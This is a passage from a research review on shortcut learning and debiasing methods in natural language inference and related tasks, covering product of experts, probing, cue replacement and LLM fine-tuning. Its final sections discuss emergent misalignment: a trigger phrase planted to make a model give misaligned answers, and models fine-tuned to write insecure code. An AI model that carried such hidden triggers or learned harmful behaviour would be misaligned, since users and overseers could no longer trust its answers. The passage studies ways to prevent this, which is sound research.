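Each bias-only model helped mainly with its own cue. Scores on HANS fell slightly after training against hypothesis cues, but the drop is within the normal variation between runs, so it isn't good evidence that the model replaced one shortcut with another. Using both bias-only models gave most of the benefit of each.

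He et al. got a very different result. Training against a hypothesis-only bias model raised F1 on misleading lexical overlap pairs from 8 to 80, more than their overlap features did, even though a hypothesis-only model cannot detect overlap. The extra training passes may explain this, or it may be chance, since scores on this part of HANS vary most between runs.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also trained BERT on SNLI and tested it on other datasets. Both methods improved accuracy on all ten datasets outside SNLI and MNLI, the debiased focal loss by 0.7 to 1.7 points and the product of experts by 0.2 to 3.8 points. Neither helped on MNLI's matched set, which has much the same cues as SNLI. The reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tuned the strength of the debiasing on development data from each target dataset.

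A model can also stop using a cue in its predictions but still encode it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) examines the bias that remains inside debiased models.

### Weak models as bias-only models

The methods above require someone to identify the shortcut and build a model of it. Later versions instead use a model too small or too briefly trained to learn much besides shortcuts.

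Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, first tested this idea with an artificial cue. They added a code that usually named the right label to 30% of the MNLI training examples. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test examples where the code was right and almost 0% where it was wrong. They therefore fine-tuned a copy of BERT for three passes on only 2,000 ordinary MNLI examples and used it as the bias-only model for the remaining examples.

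This model seems to pick up several shortcuts at once. Across training runs, it scored 79% to 85% on examples that a word-overlap classifier could solve and 56% to 59% on the others. The gap was similar for hypothesis cues.

However, the bias-only model is badly overconfident. Utama and colleagues chose training settings that gave it 60% to 70% accuracy and more than 90% confidence on over 90% of its predictions. They argue that high confidence helps identify biased examples, but Xiong and colleagues' analysis implies that it should cause overcorrection. If the bias-only model gives a label 90% probability and is right 65% of the time, a main model with no other evidence would learn to give that label only 9%.

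Utama and colleagues reduce the effect by annealing, which gradually flattens the bias-only model's probabilities during training. Without annealing, the product scored 68.5% on HANS and 80.7% on MNLI, compared with 61.5% and 84.5% for ordinary BERT. With annealing, it scored 66.8% and 81.9%. In an experiment on duplicate questions, flattening the probabilities completely by the end of training brought performance on PAWS back down to ordinary BERT's level, so BERT can evidently still pick up a shortcut late in training.

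Sanh and colleagues used a small model instead of a small dataset. They trained TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, on all of MNLI. It scored 67% on MNLI, and on HANS it predicted "entailment" almost every time. They examined 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 43% it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis with a negation word, and in another 43% it had predicted entailment for a pair with high word overlap. TinyBERT had learned the two best-known shortcuts in MNLI without guidance. It also tended to predict contradiction for hypotheses with words like "dull" and "boring", which may be another cue.

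Training BERT against TinyBERT raised accuracy on misleading HANS pairs from 27% to 56%, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98% to 81% and MNLI accuracy fell by about three points. Adding the ordinary cross-entropy loss to the product's loss reversed much of these declines, raising accuracy to 95% on entailed pairs and 83.3% on MNLI, but it lowered accuracy on misleading pairs to 41%.

In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) derive the bias model from the main model's shallow representations and train both together, which removes the need for a separate weak network.

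Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, changed how the weak model learns. They found that a model trained on all three labels at once picks up shortcuts more slowly than one trained on yes-or-no questions. They therefore trained a small classifier for each label, such as "contradiction or not", with more weight on that label's easy examples, and used the combined output of these "bias experts" as b in the product. The next table gives the scores they collected for these methods.

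| Bias-only model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 62.4% |
| BERT trained on 2,000 examples, with annealing | 81.9% | 66.8% |
| TinyBERT, with cross-entropy added | 83.3% | 67.9% |
| Shallow representations of the main model | 83.2% | 71.2% |
| Bias experts | 82.7% | 72.6% |

The bias experts gave the highest HANS score, and accuracy on entailed pairs stayed at 93.5%. Even so, BERT got only 26% of the misleading subsequence pairs right, up from 10%. Jeon and colleagues used a different weighting exponent for each task. They leave it to future work to find a way to tune such settings without using information about the bias.

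Training against each of the four weak models lowered the main model's MNLI score by 1.2 to 2.6 points. Like AFLite, a weak model cannot distinguish shortcuts from easy but valid inferences, so the product of experts makes the main model less likely to learn either. The drop was larger for duplicate questions, where F1 on duplicates fell from 87.9 to 84.3 with a bias-only model for word overlap and to 77.4 with a briefly trained BERT.

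In return, the weak models may protect against more cues. Utama and colleagues tested confidence regularization on four other NLI datasets without tuning it for them. With a bias-only model for word overlap, accuracy rose by 1.2 and 1.4 points on two datasets and fell by 0.5 and 0.6 points on the other two. With the briefly trained BERT, it rose on all four, by 0.4 to 3.0 points.

### A 2026 test on SNLI

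Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained a small ELECTRA model on all of SNLI, using a hypothesis-only model to represent the shortcut. Debiasing lowered test accuracy from 89.3% to 89.1% and reduced the share of examples on which the main model agreed with the hypothesis-only model from 49.9% to 45.0%.

The method is a form of reweighting, despite the title. It divides each example's loss by approximately c^1.5, where c is the hypothesis-only model's confidence in its top predicted label, even if that label is wrong. The method therefore also gives less weight to the hypothesis-only model's confident mistakes, which are the examples that a product of experts emphasises most.

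The fall in agreement is hard to interpret because even a perfect NLI model would agree with the hypothesis-only model as often as the latter was right. Mathew gives two figures for the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, 45.8% and 57.7%. If the first is correct, debiasing removed all of the excess agreement, about four points. If the second is correct, even the ordinary model agreed less often than a perfect one would, and the fall is weak evidence about reliance on shortcuts.

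Mathew also tested 150 SNLI pairs that combine a negation word with high word overlap. Accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found similar gains with BERT on the SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Accuracy rose from 80.5% to 82.2% with product of experts and to 83.0% with the debiased focal loss.

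## Whether a fixed shortcut disappears or is replaced

When a debiased model scores higher on HANS, it may have stopped using word overlap, it may still detect the overlap but give it less influence on the answer, or it may have moved to a cue that HANS does not test. Each of these outcomes needs its own measurement. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that a test on a known shortcut doesn't show whether the model now uses relevant features instead.

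- If the model has stopped using the cue, adding or removing it should not change the prediction as long as the right answer stays the same. The test has to include cases where the cue points to the right answer, because a model that has learned to do the opposite of what the cue suggests also does well on misleading cases.
- If the model has only suppressed the cue, it can pass that test while its internal activations still carry the cue. A classifier trained on the activations can detect this. Altering the activations and watching the output shows whether the cue still affects any answers.
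- If another cue has taken over, the model's predictions follow that cue more closely than they did before debiasing.

A model can also suppress one cue and rely more on another at the same time.

A second cue is hard to test for when nobody has named it. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to propose candidates. The model reads batches of training texts without their labels, suggests surface patterns that recur in them, and writes a short program for each pattern that checks whether any given text contains it.

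### Probing debiased models

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's internal representation of it, while the model stays fixed. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov used probes to look for suppressed cues. They removed BERT's output layer and trained linear probes on its representation of each sentence pair. One probe predicted whether the hypothesis contained any of 27 negation words, another whether all its words occurred in the premise, and a third whether it was a subsequence of the premise. Half of each probe's examples had the property it predicted.

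A probe's accuracy can mislead, because the probe may memorise examples or work out the property for itself. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured description length, the number of bits needed to send the property labels to someone who already has the representations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels so far and use it to encode the next block, in which a label with predicted probability p costs −log₂ p bits. The easier the property is to extract, the sooner the labels become cheap. Compression compares the total with the cost of sending the labels without a probe:

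C = n log₂ K / L,

where n is the number of examples, K the number of possible labels and L the number of bits used. For 18,542 examples with two labels, a compression of 3.2 means about 5,800 bits, and a compression of 4.9 means about 3,800.

The experiments covered BERT models trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, with five random seeds each. The debiasing methods were product of experts, debiased focal loss and confidence regularization, with several kinds of bias-only model. The table shows some of the MNLI results, with accuracy on the HANS pairs where each heuristic gives the wrong label.

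| BERT model | Compression, overlap | HANS, overlap | Compression, subsequence | HANS, subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Confidence regularization, briefly trained BERT | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
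| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT trained jointly | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made both cues easier to extract, and on MNLI every debiasing method made them easier still. Strengthening the debiased focal loss by raising γ from 1 to 4 also increased compression. Debiased and ordinary models differed little on nine probes for linguistic properties such as tense, so the representations had not simply become richer in every respect.

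There is stronger evidence that debiasing leaves the cue in place than that more debiasing always makes it more accessible. Improvement on challenge sets correlated positively with compression in six of seven comparisons across methods, with coefficients from 0.29 to 0.76. But each comparison had only six to eight models, too few for any of these correlations to be statistically significant on its own. On SNLI, two methods improved HANS scores even though they made overlap harder to extract than in ordinary BERT.

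Mendelson and Belinkov did not establish why the cue becomes more accessible. One possibility is that a model has to detect a cue to correct for it. In the earlier calculation, the debiased focal loss made a model treat the cue as evidence against the label associated with it, which the model could not do without representing the cue.

### What a probe implies about behaviour

The debiased models got more of the misleading pairs right, and the probing results don't show that their predictions are still biased. Probing is correlational, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains, so information that a probe can decode may play no part in the output. Even a perfect NLI model would have to represent the word "not". The practical risk is that further fine-tuning could make the model use the cue again, but Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this.

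A probe's failure to find a cue is also weak evidence that the cue is gone. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) describes a probe for gender that perfectly separates pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". On the same model, its score falls to 0.70 on realistic text and 0.55 on a small sample (0.5 is chance). Mendelson and Belinkov avoided this problem by probing every model with the same examples.

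Researchers have to intervene on the part of a model that carries a cue to show that the model uses it. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names as a shortcut in film reviews and found attention heads that pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching off those heads reduced the effect of the names.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, ran a similar test on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, after training them to give the same answer with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". For the errors that hints still caused, they reset a few attention heads to their values for the prompt without the hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most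 12%. The heads that carried hints before training therefore still carried them afterwards. However, most of these errors came from kinds of hint that the training had not covered, so they are weaker evidence about the kind it did cover.

The suppression also did not happen at the output. For two of the four training methods, the change was mainly in layers before these heads, which suggests that less of the hint's influence reached the heads.

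### Whac-A-Mole in image classifiers

The best-known evidence that models replace one cue with another comes from vision. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for classifying cars as urban types, such as sedans, or country types, such as trucks. Each picture has a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car's type 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of the pictures.

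Li and colleagues gave four debiasing methods that need shortcut labels the labels for one cue or for both. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between accuracy on test pictures with misleading cues and accuracy on the training distribution. Group DRO concentrates training on the groups of pictures with the highest loss, and subsampling discards pictures until the groups are equal in size.

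| Cue treated | Method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | Group DRO | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Background | Subsampling | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Object | Group DRO | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Object | Subsampling | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Both | Group DRO | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

With labels for only one cue, all four methods multiplied the loss from the other cue by 1.2 to 3.9. But they still did better than ordinary training in the worst case, on pictures where both cues were misleading.

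Methods that infer the shortcut from a weak model had a related problem. Just Train Twice, for example, gives more weight to images that a briefly trained model gets wrong. After one pass through the data, that model's predictions matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Using the one-pass model reduced the accuracy loss from misleading backgrounds to 8.1 points but raised the loss from misleading objects to 13.3. Using the two-pass model raised the background loss to 23.3 points and reduced the object loss to 5.3. The briefly trained BERT models used to debias NLI classifiers may be just as sensitive to training time.

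The effects were smaller for shortcuts that occur naturally in ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark, and adding one to test pictures raised an ordinary model's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. For a model trained to rely less on texture, the increase was 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures of cartons, so the six-point difference is three pictures.

Li and colleagues largely avoided the trade-off by training a separate output layer for each kind of altered picture and combining the layers' predictions. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but the method requires a list of the cues. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026), methods that instead asked a language model for the cue performed worse on UrbanCars than a classifier without debiasing.

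### Two planted cues in text

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, ran a comparable experiment on BERT. They built six two-label tasks and planted two cues in each training set. In one task, BERT had to tell synonyms from antonyms in sentences such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness". For the word cue, they replaced "hate" with "like" in entailed pairs and with "love" in the others. For the match cue, they added an opening phrase to both sentences, using the same phrase in entailed pairs and different phrases in the others.

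The researchers debiased BERT against the word cue alone, as if they didn't know about the match cue. They measured how often BERT's predictions agreed with the label each cue suggested, on data where 50% agreement would mean no reliance on the cue. Reweighting reduced agreement with the word cue from 85–99% to 47–50%. The table shows the results for the match cue and the accuracy on examples with neither cue.

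| Task | Match cue, ordinary | Match cue, reweighted | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 53.4% | 59.0% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Compare two sums | 60.6% | 90.4% | 83.0% | 80.1% |
| Check sums for divisibility | 68.7% | 99.5% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 75.0% | 99.9% | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 63.7% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
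| Commonsense pronouns | 72.7% | 100.0% | 50.2% | 51.1% |

A challenge set for the word cue would have made the debiasing look like a complete success. In the logic task, BERT almost always gave the right answer when there were no cues, but after debiasing, its predictions still agreed with the match cue 90% of the time. A model can evidently follow a cue even when it is able to do the task.

Product of experts also increased reliance on the match cue in every task, though by less in some tasks. Confidence regularization increased it in three tasks and reduced it slightly in the other three. Ravichander and colleagues' statement that debiasing "consistently increases" reliance on the second cue is therefore too strong for that method.

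In a second experiment, the word cue was the only cue in the data. Reweighting against it raised accuracy at comparing two numbers from 86.7% to 95.5%, but no debiasing method got above 53% on commonsense pronoun resolution. Removing a shortcut does not give a model an ability it cannot learn from the data. Ravichander and colleagues report that their conclusions also held for DeBERTa-large, a stronger model. However, their planted cues are much cleaner than the cues in real datasets, and each of their datasets has at most two.

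### One NLI cue treated, the others tested

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, used the natural cues in MNLI to test whether another shortcut replaces the one removed. They trained a version of BERT against each of three bias-only models, based on word overlap, the hypothesis alone and sentence length, then tested every version on challenge sets for all three biases. Each cell gives the median accuracy over three runs, with reweighting listed first and product of experts second.

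| Cue treated | HANS (overlap) | Hard SNLI pairs (hypothesis) | Hard MNLI pairs (hypothesis) | Length stress test | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 72.2% | 73.9% | 82.2% | 83.5% |
| Word overlap | 69.2%, 71.0% | 70.9%, 71.4% | 70.6%, 70.1% | 82.3%, 81.7% | 84.2%, 82.8% |
| Hypothesis | 65.7%, 63.8% | 72.6%, 71.8% | 74.7%, 73.0% | 81.6%, 81.1% | 84.3%, 83.3% |
| Sentence length | 56.9%, 59.5% | 72.6%, 72.3% | 75.2%, 73.3% | 82.6%, 82.7% | 80.3%, 80.9% |

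Two results look as if one shortcut replaced another. Training against word overlap lowered accuracy on the hard MNLI pairs by three to four points, and training against sentence length lowered accuracy on HANS by four to seven points. But the hard MNLI set has only about 370 pairs, so the first drop is about 14 pairs at most. Training against length also lowered ordinary MNLI accuracy by about three points, which suggests it made BERT worse in general. Replacement therefore looks much weaker with these natural cues than with planted ones.

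Liu and colleagues tried three ways of treating all three cues at once. Multiplying the three sets of example weights together reduced accuracy on HANS to 54.6%, below that of ordinary BERT. Multiplying the main model's probabilities by those of all three bias-only models gave 61.5%. Combining three separately reweighted models gave 72.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MNLI, but some of that gain may come simply from using three models, since the comparison did not include an ensemble of three ordinary ones.

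### When to expect replacement

Debiasing against one cue leaves other cues in the training data that still predict the label, so using them still reduces the loss. While a strong cue is available, learning other features reduces the loss little further. Once debiasing removes that cue, the model's reliance on the easiest remaining feature is likely to increase the most. This fits the results on planted cues, where comparing two numbers is easy enough to compete with the match cue but checking sums for divisibility is not. The same argument applies to a model trained on a corrected reward if other cues still raise its score.

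A second cue can also do more damage without gaining any weight. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows this with a linear classifier for two labels. Suppose that each feature points to the right label with probability ρ, independently of the others given the label. Logistic regression then gives each feature a vote of

s = log(ρ / (1 − ρ)),

and the classifier is right when the votes for the correct label outweigh the votes against it. A complete fix for one cue sets its vote to zero and leaves the other votes as they were.

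Suppose the shape of a car indicates the right label 85% of the time, the background 95% and the object 90%. Their votes are 1.73, 2.94 and 2.20. If only the object misleads, the total is 1.73 + 2.94 − 2.20 = 2.47, and the classifier is right. After a fix for the background, the total is 1.73 − 2.20 = −0.47, and the classifier is wrong. The object's vote hasn't changed, but the background no longer cancels it. Alavi calls this a loss of accidental support. It happens exactly when the original total is positive but no larger than the vote the fix removes. When the background and the object both mislead, the fix improves the total from −3.41 to −0.47, so the worst case gets better, as it did on UrbanCars.

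Alavi found the same pattern in photographs of birds with two planted cues, the background and a watermark. Training against the background raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. In another experiment, training against four of eight planted cues lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

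Loss of support could also explain part of the increase that Ravichander and colleagues measured, since a cue can determine more answers once a competing cue is gone, even if the model gives it no more weight. To test whether the model gives a cue more weight, researchers have to change only that cue and measure how much the model's scores change, not just how often its answer changes. The wrong answers are equally bad for users whichever explanation is correct.

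In this linear model, the remaining cues cause no errors if the robust feature outweighs all of them together. If the car's shape were right 95% of the time, its weight of 2.94 would exceed the object's 2.20, and fixing the background shortcut would be enough. The shortcut should also not be replaced if the remaining cues stop predicting the label, either because the developers balance the data or because the fix covers those cues too.

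Invariant risk minimization is meant to cover several cues without a list of them. It trains on data from several sources and penalises reliance on features whose relation to the label differs between sources. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports that it rejected a range of shortcuts in text classification, but that the penalty needed careful tuning for cues with a meaning of their own. Alavi instead trained an NLI model on 12 kinds of rewriting that keep the label the same. Using all 12 raised accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 64.7%. No method of selecting among them raised it more.

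### Evidence from chat models

*Beacon* (2025) reports a "whack-a-mole" effect in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Emotional framing accounted for 62.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors, so the researchers added an instruction to disregard it. Accuracy then fell from 88.0% to 78.7%, and a new type of error, related to tone, made up 31% of the errors. Emotional framing still accounted for the other 69% of this larger total. Because the instruction failed to suppress the first bias, the result is poor evidence that a second one replaced it.

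Replacement may be less likely among the hints that chat models follow. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tested four types of hint and found that, in three of five models, resetting just eight attention heads undid most of the changes the hints caused in answers. If several types of hint depend on the same heads, weakening those heads could reduce reliance on all of them. When Gupta and colleagues trained models against one type of hint, reliance on five other types generally fell by less than reliance on that type, and in one case it barely changed.

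Gupta and colleagues' results also include a possible replacement shortcut that no test of hints would have caught. After one of the four training methods, Gemma answered "D" to 54% of the questions without a hint. A model that prefers "D" appears to resist any hint that names another letter. When they compared this method with the original model given a similar preference, much of the method's apparent advantage on hints not used in training disappeared.

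## Removing shortcuts when large language models are fine-tuned or queried

Most of the debiasing methods so far were designed for BERT-sized models fine-tuned on one labelled dataset. Current language models learn from far more text and often answer without any training on the task. The old shortcuts seem to affect these models less, but recent tests still detect those shortcuts, and fine-tuning can add new ones.

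### Shortcut tests on larger models

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, measured how much pretraining helps. After fine-tuning on MNLI, a BERT model without pretraining scored 50% on HANS, which is chance. The pretrained version scored 62.5%, and large RoBERTa scored 77.1%.

These gains depended on the few training pairs that contradict the word-overlap heuristic. When Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailed pairs with the highest overlap, a few percent of the data, the accuracy of most pretrained models on HANS fell to about chance. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop. Pretraining had made the models better at learning from rare counterexamples, but they still needed some in the fine-tuning data.

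Harder patterns need more counterexamples. The training data contained 247 counterexamples in which the questions share most of their words, but no model scored above 43% on PAWS, which tests such questions. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and often differ only in word order.

Models with billions of parameters can still fail HANS after fine-tuning. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained two such models on a small part of MNLI. The table compares them with Tu and colleagues' models and with GPT-4o, which *When Does Meaning Backfire?* tested without fine-tuning.

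| Model | Training on MNLI | MNLI | HANS | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Full | 84.5% | 62.5% | – |
| RoBERTa, large | Full | 89.1% | 77.1% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Small part | 92.0% | 69.6% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Small part | 92.8% | 72.2% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4o | None | 91% | 82% | – |

The set-ups differ too much to show whether fine-tuning made the larger models worse. But size alone evidently doesn't remove the word-overlap shortcut, since Llama did better than RoBERTa on MNLI and worse on HANS.

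Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models, including newer ones such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They deleted words that a reader would need and measured how much of each model's above-chance performance remained:

R = 100 × (s_altered − c) / (s_intact − c),

where the s terms are scores on altered and intact text and c is the score expected from guessing. OLMo 3 32B scored 89.3% on intact MNLI pairs and had an R of 70 without nouns, so it still got about 73% right. The seven models that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance performance on MNLI. They kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers had to fool a strong model, which left fewer cues.

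The models might have memorised MNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built new pairs from text written after 1 September 2026. Of these, 168 imitated MNLI's style and 148 avoided its best-known cues. When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). The order reversed when everything except nouns and verbs was removed, including cue words such as "not" and "never".

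The models can therefore use the old cues when little else is left, but this doesn't show that they depend on those cues when given complete sentences. On intact pairs without the cues, all eight models scored between 93% and 98%. The two sets of pairs also differed in other ways, such as the length of the hypotheses.

*Caliper* (2026) replaced nouns that could serve as cues in causal reasoning questions, and nine leading models lost an average of 29.6 points on one benchmark and 18.0 on another. Some of this loss may come from missing information, because common-sense questions depend on what their nouns mean.

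A model can also learn a shortcut from solved examples in its prompt. If every example that mentions a city has a negative label, the model may label the next text about a city negative too. Song, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* that larger models are often more prone to such shortcuts, possibly because they learn more from the examples.

### Planted correlations in post-training

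Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three post-training methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one.
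- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses separate judgements of answers as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

The researchers planted a misleading pattern in 10% or 90% of the training examples. Some patterns were harmless additions, such as an unnecessary date in every good answer. Others restricted the data, for example to questions whose answer was between 1 and 5. The table gives average accuracy for the three models, first with 10% and then with 90% of the examples affected.

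| Task | Pattern in the good answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Maths | Lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Questions about a document | Contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions about a document | Come from the last 70% of the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
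| Questions about a document | Are always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Following instructions | Use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5% → 32.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% | 38.4% → 39.9% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are better suited to maths and SFT to questions about documents. But those differences were already present at 10%, and the experiment had no condition without planted patterns, so they may have little to do with shortcuts. The change from 10% to 90% is more informative. DPO held up best, losing at most 3 points on any task, while SFT lost almost 36 points when every good answer was "no answer".

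DPO's stability may simply reflect lighter training. SFT made three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one pass at 0.000003. Accuracy also fails to capture some reliance on shortcuts, because a correct answer with a pointless date added is still scored as correct.

### Naming the shortcut in the training prompt

Inoculation prompting allows developers to train on flawed answers without rewriting them. The method in *Inoculation Prompting* has three steps.

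1. Write a short system prompt that calls for the unwanted behaviour.
2. Add it to the training examples that show the behaviour, and fine-tune as usual.
3. Leave the prompt out when using the model.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English and still often used capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model still often answered in Spanish but didn't use capitals.

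The method also reduced emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect for three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

Developers have to name the unwanted behaviour in advance, but a general description can be enough. In another experiment, a trigger phrase in the user's message caused the model to give misaligned answers. A training prompt that mentioned only "an unusual token" prevented most of these answers, while prompts that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective. A prompt that mentioned writing code but not the errors in it also failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

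Inoculation resembles product of experts, because both methods account for the shortcut during training with something that is removed afterwards. Product of experts uses a bias-only model, and inoculation uses a prompt. Suppose a model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 1% with an ordinary prompt and 95% with the inoculation prompt. The gradient of the loss with respect to that answer's logit then has magnitude 0.99 with the ordinary prompt and 0.05 with the inoculation prompt, so training with the inoculation prompt changes the weights little in favour of Spanish.

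Both methods can also overcorrect. A second 2025 paper called *Inoculation Prompting* describes a case where the prompt called for more of a trait than the training target contained, and training then reduced the trait. An overconfident bias-only model has a similar effect.

Developers can discard a bias-only model, but an inoculated model may still misbehave in response to other prompts. The system prompt "You write insecure code" brought back broad misalignment, even though it had not appeared in training and didn't ask for harmful answers. Most of these experiments also concern traits of the output, such as its language, so they are only indirect evidence about input cues like word overlap.

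Gao and colleagues address word overlap directly, and also write the misleading rule into a prompt. Their method, contrastive prior steering, computes the loss on every training example three times: without extra text (L₀), after a statement of the right principle (L₊) and after a statement of the misleading rule (L₋). It then minimises

L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋),

where λ and γ are positive constants. The minus sign discourages the model from giving the training answer when the prompt recommends the misleading rule. Inoculation does the reverse and trains the model to give that answer. The difference makes sense because contrastive prior steering also trains on every example without a prompt, so the model could still learn the shortcut there.

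The method raised accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 39.2% to 47.5% for Llama and from 45.1% to 50.3% for Qwen. Accuracy on entailed pairs fell by at most 1.2 points, so the models had not simply become more reluctant to answer "entailment". Both models still got about half of the non-entailed pairs wrong.

Gao and colleagues also tested models on medical diagnosis. The training cases included a suggested diagnosis that was correct 70% of the time, and the test cases included a wrong one. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 37.0% accuracy, and contrastive prior steering gave 45.2%. Stating both rules in one training prompt, without changing the loss, gave only 20.7%.

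### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

Other methods act inside the model. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. It requires a known direction v in the model's activations that represents the unwanted concept. If v has length 1, ablation replaces an activation h with

h − (v · h)v,

which removes the part of h that lies along v. Doing this throughout fine-tuning prevents the model from using that direction to fit the training data.

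Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object that the original model may need the concept for legitimate purposes. Their method, GRASP, is designed to prevent only new reliance on the concept, without editing the activations or requiring anyone to name the concept. GRASP uses LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small update for each of many weight matrices.

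1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and save the updates.
2. For each matrix, find the strongest single pattern in the update. This consists of an input direction v and an output direction u, the update's top singular vectors.
3. Discard the updates and start again from the original model. At every training step, remove that pattern from the gradient g:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

The strongest pattern is the shortcut only if the shortcut pushes the weights in the same direction in every example and has a stronger overall effect than the task. The task should also involve many different skills. Suppose the task has a total strength of 5, spread evenly over 25 directions. It then has a strength of 1 in each direction, because the squares add up to 25. A shortcut with a strength of 10 in one direction would stand out, and removing it would take away little of what the model learns about the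 task.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested GRASP on a 32-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned to write insecure code. They wanted to keep this narrow skill while preventing misaligned answers to general questions. One version of CAFT finds its directions with principal component analysis (PCA), and the other uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

| Training | Concept labelled | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
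|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | Yes | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE | Yes | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, two passes | No | 0.0% | 86.2% |
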